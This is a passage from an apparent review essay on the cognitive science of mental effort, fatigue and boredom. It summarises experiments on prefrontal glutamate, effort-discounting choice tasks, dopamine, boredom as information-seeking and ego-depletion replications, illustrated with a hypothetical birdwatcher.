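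Another suggestion is that precision is what takes energy. Manohar, Muhammed and colleagues (2019), in *Motivation dynamically increases noise resistance by internal feedback during movement*, offered 21 volunteers up to 50 pence for each quick glance at a target. Larger rewards made the volunteers' eye movements faster and more accurate, and they corrected more of their errors mid-movement. Manohar and colleagues think the brain does this with stronger correcting signals, which take extra neural activity, and that it may steady thoughts in a similar way. They did not measure the energy involved.

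### Glutamate after a day of hard work

Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, looked for a chemical change in the brain regions that exert cognitive control. They doubted that fatigue was only a prompt to switch to a better activity, because people with burnout or depression are often too tired to enjoy anything else. They were particularly interested in glutamate, the main chemical that neurons use to excite one another. A neuron that releases a lot of glutamate may run short, and too much of it outside the cells disrupts signalling and can be toxic.

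Their 40 participants worked for six and a quarter hours. A letter appeared every 1.6 seconds, and participants either did an N-back or sorted the letters by one of two rules, depending on the colour. The hard-work group of 24 did a 3-back and had 12 rule changes in every 24 letters. The other 16 did a 1-back and had one rule change. Both groups worked for the same time, so the length of the day could not explain a difference between them.

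After each block of 24 letters, participants made four choices between a small reward with little or no drawback and 50 euros with a larger one. The drawback was a delay, half an hour of letter sorting, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a risk of getting nothing. Wiehler and colleagues had adjusted the small rewards so that each person began the day choosing them about half the time. In three of the five sessions, they also scanned the left lateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in control, and the visual cortex for comparison. They used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which measures chemicals in living tissue.

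| Change over the day | Hard tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the tasks | Slight fall | Slight fall |
| Self-rated fatigue | Rise | Rise |
| Choice of low-cost options | Rise | No clear change |
| Glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex | Roughly steady | Fall |
| Diffusion of glutamate and glutamine in the same region | Rise | Roughly steady |

The hard tasks changed what people chose more than what they could do. Both groups stayed above 80% accuracy and reported similar tiredness, but the group with the hard tasks became less willing to wait, cycle or do more letter sorting for the larger reward. This group's willingness to take risks did not change in the same way, which makes sense if the hard tasks had made people less willing to exert control, since holding a lottery ticket requires none. Their pupils also widened less while they were choosing, a sign that they were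 putting less effort into the decision.

The chemical results are weaker. By the end of the day, the group with hard tasks had more glutamate in the prefrontal cortex than the group with easy tasks, but not in the visual cortex. Wiehler and colleagues scaled the measurements in three ways, and the difference was statistically significant in two of them (p = 0.03) but not in the third (p = 0.10). They had expected glutamate to rise in the hard-task group, but the difference came from a fall in the easy-task group. They suggest that the unfamiliar scanner had raised everyone's glutamate in the morning, and that the level then fell only in people with easy tasks. Participants whose choices shifted more also tended to show a larger rise in diffusion (r = 0.43), which could mean that more glutamate was outside the cells. The shift in choices was not significantly linked to the amount of glutamate.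 Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlational.

Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, showed that the measured difference between the groups is too large to be explained by glutamate building up outside the cells. The groups differed by 10–11%, or about 1 millimole per litre averaged over the tissue. The space outside the cells is only about a fifth of the volume, so the build-up there would have to be about 5 millimoles per litre, roughly a hundred times the concentration that kills neurons within minutes. Möller estimated that even if every synapse released its glutamate at once, the scanner would register a rise of only 0.15%.

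Möller's more ordinary explanation for the gap is that people with easy tasks may have settled into a routine, so their prefrontal cortex had less to do and needed less energy, while people with hard tasks never did. Wiehler and colleagues took no scan before the work began, so their data cannot rule this out. Möller does not dispute the change in people's choices, and he thinks hard work might still exhaust some other resource. But his argument removes most of the reason for thinking that control is costly because the brain has to clear away toxic glutamate.

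Later work has not settled the matter. Barakat, Brochard and colleagues (2025), in *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex*, used a stronger scanner to measure people's brain chemistry before they chose between easy and hard tasks. In 69 people, levels of glutamate, aspartate and lactate in and around the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex helped predict how often a person chose the harder mental task, but levels in the anterior insula did not. Barakat and colleagues checked the predictions on only a fifth of the participants, about 14 people. The study also concerns lasting differences between people, so it doesn't show whether a day's work has any effect.

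Read, Lamalle and colleagues (2025) plan a closer test at the University of Liège. They intend to scan 50 adults during and after hard or easy work to see whether glutamate and glutamine rise with fatigue and fall again with rest. Their poster, *Characterization of glutamatergic changes associated with mental fatigue*, gives the design and predictions but no results yet.

The evidence that the lateral prefrontal cortex plays some part is firmer. In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) disrupted the region with brain stimulation before people chose whether to do a memory task. The stimulation strengthened *effort discounting*, the fall in a reward's value when it takes more mental effort to earn. It also reduced the fatigue that built up as people kept working, according to a model fitted to their choices. So the region affects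 both the willingness to start and the tiredness that follows, but the study doesn't show which chemical, if any, is responsible.

### How the cost depends on a person's other goals

If the cost is chemical, it shouldn't matter what the work is for. Comparing records all evening should tire the birdwatcher's prefrontal cortex equally whether the records are about warblers or containers, if both tasks need the same amount of control. Wiehler and colleagues' results give this some support, because hours of sorting letters made people less willing to cycle or to wait for money. We would expect fatigue to build up in one activity and carry over to others if the same machinery serves many aims, as the goal-slot picture requires. But the participants worked for money throughout, so the experiment did not compare goals.

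Interference could also make thinking equally hard for every goal, since it depends on how much the representations overlap and not on what the person wants. Practice may reduce that overlap, though. Otto and colleagues suggest that broad, shared representations are most useful when a task is new, and more separate ones when it is familiar. Ten years of warbler records may therefore have made that kind of thinking easier for the birdwatcher. If she took up shipping tomorrow, some of the work would take more effort because her brain had been organised by birdwatching.

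Opportunity cost is different because it depends directly on her other goals. A good evening for migrating birds could raise the opportunity cost of working on the shipping puzzle and so lower her score, even if the puzzle and her ability stayed the same.

An agent with a single goal would also have opportunity costs, since time spent on one subtask is lost to another, but all of its alternatives would serve the same goal. When the birdwatcher's thoughts drift from the containers to the marsh, she is thinking about something she wanted before anyone gave her the puzzle and still wants. Paying her more can outweigh that opportunity cost, but it would disappear only if she stopped caring about the birds.

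## Choice experiments that put a price on mental effort

Money might persuade the birdwatcher to keep reading shipping records, even if it doesn't stop her thinking about the marsh. Psychologists have two main ways to measure how much persuading people need. Both give people a choice between an easy mental task and a hard one. Researchers record either which task people choose or how much pay they give up to do the easy one.

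### Choosing between two decks

Psychologists had assumed for decades that people avoid hard thinking when they can, but Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, found no direct test of this, so they designed one, called *demand selection*. In their first experiment, 43 people saw two face-down decks of cards on a screen and turned over 500 cards, choosing either deck each time. Every card showed a digit. If the digit was blue, they said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, they said whether it was even. Nobody told them that the decks differed in how often the colour changed. In one deck, the colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time, so people could mostly stick to one rule, while in the other it matched only 10% of the time, so they had to keep switching.

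On average, people took 68% of their cards from the easier deck, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other. The experimenters had told them that the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they had no reason to think the easier deck would get them home sooner. Dislike of mistakes doesn't explain the result well either. Fourteen people made mistakes at a higher rate on the easier deck, and they still chose it 80% of the time. Even the 12 people who had noticed no difference between the decks took 71% of their cards from the easier one.

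Other tasks gave similar results. When one option led to subtractions that required carrying a digit and the other to subtractions that didn't, people chose the easier option 73% of the time. A few people in the early experiments seemed to prefer the harder option, but they may just have liked its colour or its position on the screen. When Kool and colleagues changed the look and position of the options several times during a session, nobody showed a strong preference for the harder one.

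People might also choose easier tasks because they finish them sooner. To test this, Kool and colleagues used a game in which players won by either filling or clearing a board of 88 squares, a few squares at a time. Switching from filling to clearing meant reversing the rule for which key to press. In many games, the number of filled squares suddenly jumped, which sometimes made the opposite aim quicker. When it did, players stuck with the slower aim 43% of the time, but they chose the slower aim only 34% of the time at the start of a game. They were evidently willing to take longer to avoid changing rules.

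A new group earned either 1 cent or 10 cents for each game they finished. They chose the slower aim 32% of the time after a jump and 30% at the start, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paying 10 cents worked no better than paying 1 cent. Either the dislike of switching was worth less than a cent, or any payment at all made people think that speed mattered.

People who avoid hard thinking are not generally worse at it, although the evidence is mixed. In one of these experiments, 19 people first took a test of how much switching rules slowed them down, and those who slowed more tended to avoid switching more afterwards (r = 0.54). But *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* (2019) reports that, among 811 people, those with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more (r = 0.21), possibly because they worked out sooner which option was easier.

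### Adjusting the offer until people are indifferent

Demand selection shows which task people prefer, but not how much money that preference is worth to them. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured this amount with the *cognitive effort discounting paradigm*. Participants practised each level of the N-back on three runs of 64 consonants, with 1.5 seconds to answer each time. The runs included lures, letters that had appeared recently but not exactly N places back, so participants couldn't rely on familiarity alone. The experimenters named the levels by colour so that the numbers wouldn't influence people's prices.

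Participants then chose between repeating the 1-back for a smaller sum and repeating a harder level for $2.00. The offer for the 1-back started at $1.00, rose whenever they chose the harder level, and fell whenever they chose the 1-back. Each change was half as large as the last.

Suppose a woman would be equally happy with $2.00 for the 3-back or $1.40 for the 1-back. She turns down $1.00 for the 1-back, so the offer rises by 50 cents to $1.50. She accepts that, so it falls by 25 cents to $1.25. The next three offers are about $1.38, $1.44 and $1.41, and after her sixth choice the procedure settles on $1.39, a cent below the true figure. Using the true figure, the *subjective value* of the $2.00 offer is 1.40 ÷ 2.00 = 0.70. The extra cost of the 3-back is 60 cents, the amount she would give up to do the 1-back instead.

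The choices had consequences because participants had to repeat the task from one of their choices, picked at random, for the money they had accepted. The experimenters told them that payment depended on keeping up their effort, regardless of their score.

The amount people would give up to avoid the harder task rose steadily with its level. On average, 25 adults aged 18 to 30 valued a $2.00 offer for the 4-back at $0.98, so they would have given up $1.02 to do the 1-back instead. The 25 adults aged 63 to 88 valued it at $0.40, so they would have given up $1.60. The older adults made more mistakes, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. They were about as accurate on the 3-back as the younger adults were on the 4-back, yet they placed a lower value on it than the younger adults placed on the 4-back.

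Another possibility is that older people care less about a dollar. The same problem arose with Ann, who dislikes effort more, and Ben, who cares less about the reward, because a price in dollars depends on both. Westbrook and colleagues found that differences in income did not explain the age gap, but they acknowledge they can't rule this explanation out. The type of reward can also matter. In *Children and adults differ in how primary and secondary incentives modulate valuation* (2026), children and adults both valued rewards less when they had to think harder for them, but the differences between the groups depended on which reward was on offer.

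People also gave up more money to avoid the same work when the offer was larger. In a second experiment, a $1 offer for the 3-back was worth 60 cents on average, so people gave up 40 cents to avoid the effort. A $5 offer was worth $3.07, so they gave up $1.93. People with a fixed price for the work would have given up 40 cents both times. The expected value of control model could explain some increase, since it predicts that people will work harder for a larger reward and would therefore give up more to avoid the task. But these payments did not depend on accuracy, so people had little reason to plan on working harder. They may have thought of the pay they gave up as a share of the offer.

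### Which parts of the memory task people want pay for

The price people put on the N-back covers everything the task involves, so Master, Curtis and Dayan (2024), in *Wagers for work*, tried to price the parts separately. Their 100 online participants did the 1-back, the 2-back and a *3-detect* task, in which they looked for any letter that appeared three times in a row. Before each round, they named a fair wage between 1 and 5 points. The computer then drew an offer at random. If the offer was higher than their wage, they did the task and received the offer. Otherwise they did an easier task, watching for the letter T, for one point.

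Under this procedure, people do best by asking for the lowest amount they would accept. Suppose a man would do the 2-back for 3 points but no less. If he asks for 4 and the computer offers 3.5, he misses a deal he would have liked. If he asks for 2 and the computer offers 2.5, he has to do the task for less than his minimum.

People asked for an average of 2.8 points for the 2-back and 2.4 each for the 3-detect and the 1-back. The 3-detect requires people to keep two letters in mind and the 1-back only one, so the number of letters can't be the main thing people want pay for. The 2-back also involves two letters, but people have to keep them in order and ignore misleading matches.

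Master and colleagues fitted models to each person's wages over 32 rounds. On the models' scale, the estimated cost was 0.62 for updating memory with a new letter, 0.60 for resisting a misleading match and 0.20 for holding more letters in mind. Updating was also needed far more often than resisting, so it cost people the most in lost earnings, an average of 0.87 cents a round. For most participants, the best model included only the cost of updating.

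Mistakes seemed to matter little, since models in which people disliked making errors or pressing buttons were the best fit for fewer than 3% of participants. But people may have asked for more because they *expected* to make mistakes on the 2-back, which they thought was harder than their scores suggested. Also, of the 270 people who agreed to take part, 170 failed a test of accuracy or attention or left before the end, and they may well have included those who disliked the work most.

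### Dopamine and the willingness to think hard

Dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other, affects how hard people are willing to work for a reward. The evidence is clearest for physical effort. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine. *Catecholaminergic modulation of the cost of cognitive control in healthy older adults* (2020) describes an experiment in which Parkinson's patients without their medication gave up rewards to avoid squeezing a handgrip. With medication, they chose the hard squeezes as often as healthy people did.

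In 2020, Andrew Westbrook, who had helped to devise the discounting paradigm, and his colleagues published an experiment on how dopamine affects people's willingness to do more demanding mental work for more money. Fifty young adults did the N-back. According to Inverse's *Ritalin study explains the relationship between dopamine and achieving goals*, the researchers concluded that dopamine makes people more sensitive to the benefits of mental effort and less sensitive to its costs. If so, two people with the same goal and ability could put in different amounts of effort because of their brain chemistry.

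But dopamine affects ability too. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025), 100 people had brain scans that measured how readily they produce dopamine. They also took methylphenidate (Ritalin) and sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. Methylphenidate weakened the effect of effort on what people learned, but it also made them learn faster from rewards. Sulpiride made them less accurate, apparently because they used working memory less and forgot faster. So researchers can't assume that these drugs change only motivation.

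### Whether hard thinking is always unpleasant

People can turn down a hard task without disliking how it feels. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) examined feelings directly by combining data from 170 studies, which had 4,670 participants in total. Their 358 tasks ranged from laboratory tests to simulated combat flights and real surgery. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate, among other things, how much effort a task took and how frustrated they felt.

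Tasks that took more effort were also more frustrating, by an average of 0.85 points for each extra point of effort on the 100-point scale. The link was weaker in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America, but it hardly depended on anything else that David and colleagues examined, including people's education and how much control they had over the task. Still, average frustration was only about 35 out of 100. The analysis compared the averages of different tasks, so it doesn't show that a given person gets more frustrated as she tries harder.

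Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the effort question really measures how difficult a task is, and a person can think intensely about something she doesn't find difficult. They also point out that the studies may have left out thinking that people choose to do for themselves, which, according to theories of intrinsic motivation, should feel better the more effort it involves. The birdwatcher's evenings with her warbler records are an example.

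David and colleagues note that millions of people play chess for fun. They think such activities are pleasant despite the effort. Kool and colleagues similarly compare someone doing a crossword to a weightlifter, who puts up with the strain to get something else. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, go further and argue that people sometimes choose an activity because it takes effort. Mountaineers, for example, value a climb partly because it is so hard.

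Much of their evidence concerns the results of effort. People will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same furniture ready-made, perhaps to justify the trouble they went to. But rats and even locusts also value food more after working for it, and locusts presumably don't justify their decisions to themselves. A simpler explanation is that food seems better by contrast after an unpleasant experience. That would make the results of effort more valuable without making the effort itself less unpleasant.

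Experiments that reward effort provide more direct evidence that aversion to effort can change. In one, five rats had to run up and down an alley five times for a reward, while another five had to do it only once. The first group later put more effort into a new task, pressing a lever. Students and children rewarded for demanding mental tasks also persisted longer at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones. Psychologists call this *learned industriousness*. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest that effort becomes a sign that a reward is coming, much as a bell can become a sign of food.

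This fits the idea in Lieder and colleagues' model that people use experience to learn when control is worthwhile. It also gives the goal-slot picture some support, because a willingness to work that people acquire for one goal seems to carry over to others. But it doesn't establish that people come to enjoy the work, since effort may only have become less unpleasant. David and colleagues note that most of the classic experiments used hungry animals and measured behaviour, not feelings.

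The difficulty of the tasks may also matter. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* (2024) took each person's skill into account when setting the difficulty. In its first two experiments, the two difficulty levels were fairly close, and people were roughly indifferent between them, though some preferred the harder one.

### Whether a person's price is a stable trait

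Psychologists measure *need for cognition*, a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking, with statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve". People's answers differ a great deal. If the price someone puts on the N-back reflects a lasting trait, people with a high need for cognition should ask for less to do it.

People with a higher need for cognition do tend to want less extra money for harder tasks, but the relationship is weak. In Westbrook and colleagues' first experiment, need for cognition accounted for about 10% of the differences between people. The design may have hidden some of the relationship, because participants could never choose a harder task for less money, which someone bored by the 1-back might have preferred. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* (2023) reports the association in its title.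 The wage experiment was more confusing, because participants with a high need for cognition asked for less than those in the middle, but not significantly less than those with a low need for cognition.

A stable trait should also show up across different tasks. *Domain-general cognitive motivation* (2022) presents evidence that it does, from an experiment in which people set prices for both a memory task and understanding speech. But both prices came from the discounting method, and different methods agree much less well. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (2023) compares three effort tasks, and David and colleagues cite it as evidence that such tasks are only weakly correlated. Kührt, Pannasch and colleagues (2021) note a similar mismatch in *Dispositional individual differences in cognitive effort investment*. Earlier studies had linked need for cognition to effort discounting, and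 self-control to demand selection, but the two traits are only moderately related.

Within a single session, people are quite consistent. In Kool and colleagues' experiments, those who avoided the harder option in one run tended to avoid it in the others too. Their choices may vary more over longer periods. *Day-to-day fluctuations in motivation drive effort-based decision-making* (2025) followed people's choices over 15 days and attributed changes in those choices to changes in motivation. That study seems to have used physical effort, so it is only indirect evidence about mental effort. The price a person puts on mental effort probably depends partly on their general attitude to it and partly on the task and the day.

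### From the price of a task to performance on it

Researchers have found it hard to separate people's dislike of effort from their dislike of failure, because harder tasks usually produce more mistakes. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for accuracy and speed, and people still valued the harder levels less. But in *Exaggerated frontoparietal control over cognitive effort-based decision-making in young women with anorexia* (2024), a woman's accuracy on the N-back also helped to predict the price she put on effort. The patients were more accurate than the healthy women but found the task more frustrating. The two groups set similar prices, so good performance evidently doesn't guarantee a low price.

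A high price also doesn't mean that someone will do badly once she has agreed to do the task. An older adult who wants an extra $1.60 for the 4-back may work as hard at it as anybody else after accepting the offer. In Wiehler and colleagues' day-long experiment, hard work changed which options people chose, but their accuracy stayed high. Prices are therefore better evidence of which tasks people take on than of how well they do them.

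We also learn little from these experiments about whether the price depends on the subject matter. Kool and colleagues quote the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1954 that effort is disagreeable "except in the area of our most intense interests". Hardly anyone is intensely interested in strings of consonants, so the N-back can't test his exception. An experimenter could test it by offering the birdwatcher two versions of the same memory task, one with the songs of warblers and one with the horns of container ships, after checking that people with no interest in either found them equally hard. She would probably recognise the warblers more easily, so the experimenter would have to train her until she did equally well on both. If she still wanted more money for the ships, the price she put on her effort would depend on what she was thinking about as well as how hard she had to think.

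## Experiments on boredom and mental fatigue

Suppose the birdwatcher agrees to read the shipping records for fair pay and is able to solve the puzzle. An hour later, she may still find herself reading the same line for the third time or wondering what has landed on the marsh. If all her reasoning served the goal she had adopted, she would have no reason to stop concentrating while more work could still help.

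Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, propose that people drift off task because giving up reward now to learn sometimes leaves them better off in the long run. In their model, fatigue is a sign that it would be worthwhile to stop and go over what one already knows, and boredom is a sign that it would be worthwhile to find out something new.

### When resting is worth more than working

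The idea about fatigue comes from research on rats. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, become active when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat stands still or sleeps, these cells often fire in the order of a route, as if the rat were running it again. This is called *replay*, and it rarely happens while the rat is running. A rat that stops to replay a route therefore gives up time it could have spent running towards food.

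Agrawal and colleagues assume that replay improves later choices by working out the consequences of things the animal has already experienced. A chess player can similarly find better moves by thinking, without learning any new rules. They calculate the value of replaying one step as follows:

value of replay = γ^τ × gain × need − (1 − γ^τ) × V

The gain is how much better the agent will do each time it returns to the situation it has replayed, and the need is how often it expects to return. V is what it expects to earn if it carries on immediately. As before, γ sets how much the future counts, and τ is how long a replay takes compared with an action. The agent should rest when the result is positive, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people feel this as fatigue.

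Suppose γ is 0.9, V is 10 and a replay takes as long as an action. Resting then loses 1 in value because it delays reward. Early on, replaying a step might improve each of four later visits by 0.5, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so resting is better. Once the agent has learned more, the improvement might be only 0.1 a visit, which is worth 0.36, so the agent should keep working. In rats, replay is about 25 times as fast as running. At that speed the delay loses only about 0.04, so even the smaller improvement is worth stopping for.

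In simulations, an agent looking for a reward on a grid replayed nothing on its first attempt, because it had not yet found the reward. It then replayed a great deal, and finally stopped replaying because it had learned the route so well that more thinking could hardly improve it. It replayed much less on an easier grid, which fits the common experience that difficult tasks are more tiring.

If the task is the birdwatcher's only source of reward, the formula implies that a permanent pay rise would not change the best time for her to rest, because doubling every reward in the task, for example, doubles both the gain and V. A bonus available only for the next few minutes, however, would make her put off resting. If she has other sources of reward, she also has to compare the task with other activities.

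### When leaving is worth more than staying

Agrawal and colleagues explain boredom by adding the *value of information* to an activity's immediate reward. The value of information is how much better a person's later choices will be because of what the activity teaches her. In their example, she chooses between two options. One always gives a reward of 1. The other's reward starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 every round, with equal probability, whether or not anyone is watching.

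Someone who keeps taking the steady option learns nothing from it, and she becomes less and less sure what the changing option is worth. Checking gives her 1 less on average than taking the steady option, because the changing option's average value is still 0. But if she finds that its value has risen above 1, she can stay with it.

After two rounds, the changing option is worth 2 with a probability of a quarter, and otherwise 0 or less. Checking therefore improves each later round by 0.25 on average. After four rounds, it is worth 2 with a probability of 4/16 and 4 with a probability of 1/16, so the average improvement is 7/16, or about 0.44. If three rounds remain after the check, the expected benefit is 1.31 after four rounds, compared with 0.75 after two, which is enough to make leaving the steady option worthwhile. The table gives the benefit of checking minus what she loses by checking,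 assuming that she then sticks with whichever option looks better.

| Rounds since the start | 1 round left after checking | 3 rounds left | 10 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.25 | +1.50 |
| 4 | −0.56 | +0.31 | +3.38 |
| 6 | −0.41 | +0.78 | +4.94 |
| 8 | −0.27 | +1.19 | +6.30 |

The steady option is as good as it was at the beginning, but it is now the wrong choice. Higher pay does help here. If the steady option paid 2, then even after eight rounds, checking with three rounds left would not be worthwhile.

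### Boredom and how much a task can teach

In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people get bored when they have nothing to learn. Twenty-five students predicted numbers between 0 and 100, earning more points the closer they came. In some games, the numbers clustered around an average that the students could gradually work out. In others, the numbers were completely random. In a third kind, the computer showed students each number before they entered their prediction, so anyone could get a perfect score.

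Students found the games that displayed the answers most boring, the random games less boring, and the learnable games least boring. This ranking fits the model, because students can't improve at a game when the answers are already displayed or the outcomes are random. Boredom rose over time in all three types of game.

In another experiment, students could leave a game whenever they liked and start a new one, which was equally likely to be of any kind. The session lasted about 50 minutes however often they switched, and they could earn a bonus of up to $7. The best way to earn points was to stay for all 100 rounds in any game that displayed the answers, but nobody did. Students stayed longest in the learnable games and left the best-paying ones early, even though the next game would probably pay less. The experiment was small: Geana and colleagues report 20 participants, though their statistical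 tests imply 24.

The students may not have cared much about the points, but copying a number takes so little effort that they could have collected them even while bored. They gave up part of the reward for their assigned goal to do something more informative, although what they learned about one game's numbers was no use in the next.

Geana and colleagues then varied what people expected to do next. Forty students spent 20 minutes choosing between two options with uncertain payoffs. They knew from the start whether they would then watch an educational video, count the words in an article on mathematical typography, play a colour-matching game or continue with a similar choice task. Those who expected the video found the first task more boring than those who expected to count words. They couldn't start the video early, so its appeal gave them no reason to do the first task differently.

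Students who were more bored also chose the less familiar option more often, at least in the longer games, where they had several choices left to use what they learned. This is only a correlation, and each group had about ten people. The boredom ratings may also partly reflect contrast, since a task can seem duller next to a good video. Still, the result suggests that people's sense of what else they could be doing affects them even when they can't do it.

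### Electric shocks in an empty room

The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues asked 55 students to spend 15 minutes alone, entertaining themselves with their thoughts. The students had already felt an electric shock, and could give themselves another by pressing a button. Eder, Maas and colleagues recount in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022) that 76% had said they would pay to avoid another shock, yet 45% of the whole group pressed the button. Wilson's team concluded that thinking on purpose is so unpleasant that many people prefer pain.

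In a commentary, *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014), Fox and colleagues pointed out that 57% of the participants they counted never shocked themselves and only 17% did so more than twice. A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everyone spent almost the whole 15 minutes thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues replied in *Would you fund this movie?* (2014) that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised by the results. Participants did not much enjoy deliberate thinking even when they had time to choose their topics in advance.

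Eder and colleagues ran four experiments to find out why people press the button. They first adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful, then made it 30% stronger. In one experiment, 70 people could choose between four buttons that gave a familiar, weaker, stronger or unpredictable shock, and 89% shocked themselves. In another group, who had felt all the shocks beforehand, 80% did. In a third experiment, one button gave no shock, so people could distract themselves painlessly, but 88% still shocked themselves.

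The last experiment made thinking easier for some people by showing them pleasant topics they had listed earlier. Others saw unpleasant topics or none. Overall, 59% shocked themselves, with no significant difference between the groups. If people had only wanted to escape from their thoughts, they should have shocked themselves less when those thoughts were pleasant. Participants also shocked themselves most in the first few minutes, before boredom had much time to build up. Eder and colleagues conclude that many people shocked themselves mainly out of curiosity.

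The curiosity explanation fits the idea that people will accept something unpleasant, in this case pain, to get information. But the experiments are weak evidence that people abandon their goals. The instructions allowed people to press the button and asked them to entertain themselves, and some may have found pressing it entertaining.

### Making more mistakes when rewards are high

Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, studied people who kept working but put in less effort. In their first experiment, 32 people judged which of two squares contained more dots, doing as many rounds as they could in 20 minutes. The reward for a correct answer drifted between 5 and 95 cents. When recent rewards have been high, each second is worth more, so it can make sense to answer faster and accept more mistakes.

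For each standard deviation by which the recent average reward rose, people's odds of being right fell by about 13%, while their answers were only about 1% faster. The reward on offer in the current round made no detectable difference, although the expected value of control model predicts that people will try harder when more is at stake. They seemed to respond only to recent rewards.

In a second experiment, 50 people pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a circle. On a quarter of rounds, the circle appeared on the opposite side from the correct key, and they had to resist pressing the nearer one. People made more mistakes on these rounds when recent rewards had been high. This was true even when comparing answers given at the same speed, so haste doesn't fully explain the mistakes.

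The third experiment is the hardest to explain as a sensible trade of accuracy for speed. Its 33 participants switched between judging a square's colour and its pattern, a task in which slower answers were no more accurate than fast ones. They still made more mistakes when recent rewards had been high. Otto and Daw suggest that people withdraw effort by reflex when time seems valuable, even if they gain nothing by it. The effect was larger in people who had more trouble switching rules in an earlier practice session.

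### Whether self-control runs out

These explanations compete with *ego depletion*, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply and so weakens with use. Roy Baumeister and three colleagues introduced it in 1998. Researchers usually test it using the two-task experiment from the glucose research, with a comparison group whose first task is easy.

In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues published a replication in which 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people with the same pair of computer tasks. The average difference between the groups was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Baumeister objected that the first task had not required self-control. Kathleen Vohs, who had often worked with him, then led another replication in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 people. Its results, published in 2021, showed a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If using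 self-control for a few minutes does weaken it afterwards, the effect is far smaller than the early experiments suggested.

Agrawal and colleagues add an objection to the idea that mental fatigue comes from running out of glucose. Vision is among the brain's largest uses of glucose, so if the idea were right, recognising faces should be more tiring than long multiplication.

There is stronger evidence that people's choices change after hours of demanding work. Before the glutamate study, Blain and two colleagues found a similar shift in choices over a six-hour day. Every half hour, participants chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Those who did the hard memory and switching tasks became increasingly impatient, while those who did the easy versions did not. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, arguing that boredom should have affected the people with the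 easy tasks more.

But the result doesn't fit their own account of fatigue very well, because performance on the hard tasks stayed level all day and it isn't clear what the participants could still gain by replaying them. The account also doesn't easily explain a study in which a boring task made people report more fatigue than an effortful one did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the bored participants may have tired themselves out by mind-wandering.

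Breaks also help. In experiments by Helton and Russell, people watched for rare signals and then rested, switched to another task or carried on. Those who rested did best afterwards and those who carried on did worst. Among those who switched, the less the new task resembled the original, the more it helped. Replay could explain this, because a similar task would occupy the processes that replay needs. A simpler theory, that those processes need rest, could explain it too. To distinguish the theories, Agrawal and colleagues suggest disrupting replay during a break, perhaps with brain stimulation, and measuring whether people still recover. Forbidding breaks would not distinguish them, since both predict that people would get tired.

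### Boredom as a scheduler

One interpretation of these results is that boredom helps people divide their time among their goals. The birdwatcher had many goals before she accepted the shipping job, and if she worked on one until it was finished, she would neglect the others. Boredom serves her goals as a whole by making a task less attractive when she has little left to gain from it. A defender of the goal-slot picture could then say that the slot contains all of these goals, and that experimenters who assign a task change only a small part of its contents.

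On the other interpretation, a person's goal never fully controls the reasoning devoted to it. The students who were bored because of a video they couldn't yet watch are evidence for this, and so are the people who made extra mistakes that gained them nothing. But a scheduler could also produce such errors by relying on a rule that usually works. Outside the laboratory, people can often leave a dull activity when something better is available, so it may be efficient to lose interest without checking each time whether leaving is possible.

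An experimenter could separate the two by giving people time to learn that the rule doesn't apply. Two groups would search shipping records for errors, an hour a day for two weeks, and earn a large payment for each error. After each session, one group would spend an hour watching live film from a marsh, and the other would count words. Nobody could finish early or change activities. To allow for the pleasure of daydreaming about the marsh, the experimenter would first ask people how much they would want to be paid to give up the daydreaming, and then pay them more.

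If boredom is a scheduler that serves people's goals, the group looking forward to the marsh might miss more errors at first, but the difference should disappear as they learn that letting their attention wander costs them money and doesn't make the film come any sooner. If the difference lasted the full two weeks, their other interests would be taking attention away from a goal they had accepted and had good reason to pursue.

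## Attention experiments with objects that once brought reward

Suppose one of the ships in the birdwatcher's records is called *Blackcap*, which is also the name of a warbler. She is looking for a wrong date, so the ships' names don't matter, but her eye may go to *Blackcap* anyway. This could happen even if she is trying as hard as she can, because it concerns where her attention goes, not how much effort she makes. Part of her attention would still be following something she cared about before she took the job.

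In these experiments, people first earn small sums of money by finding shapes of a certain colour. Psychologists then give them a new task in which the colour is useless and measure whether it still distracts them.

### The priority map

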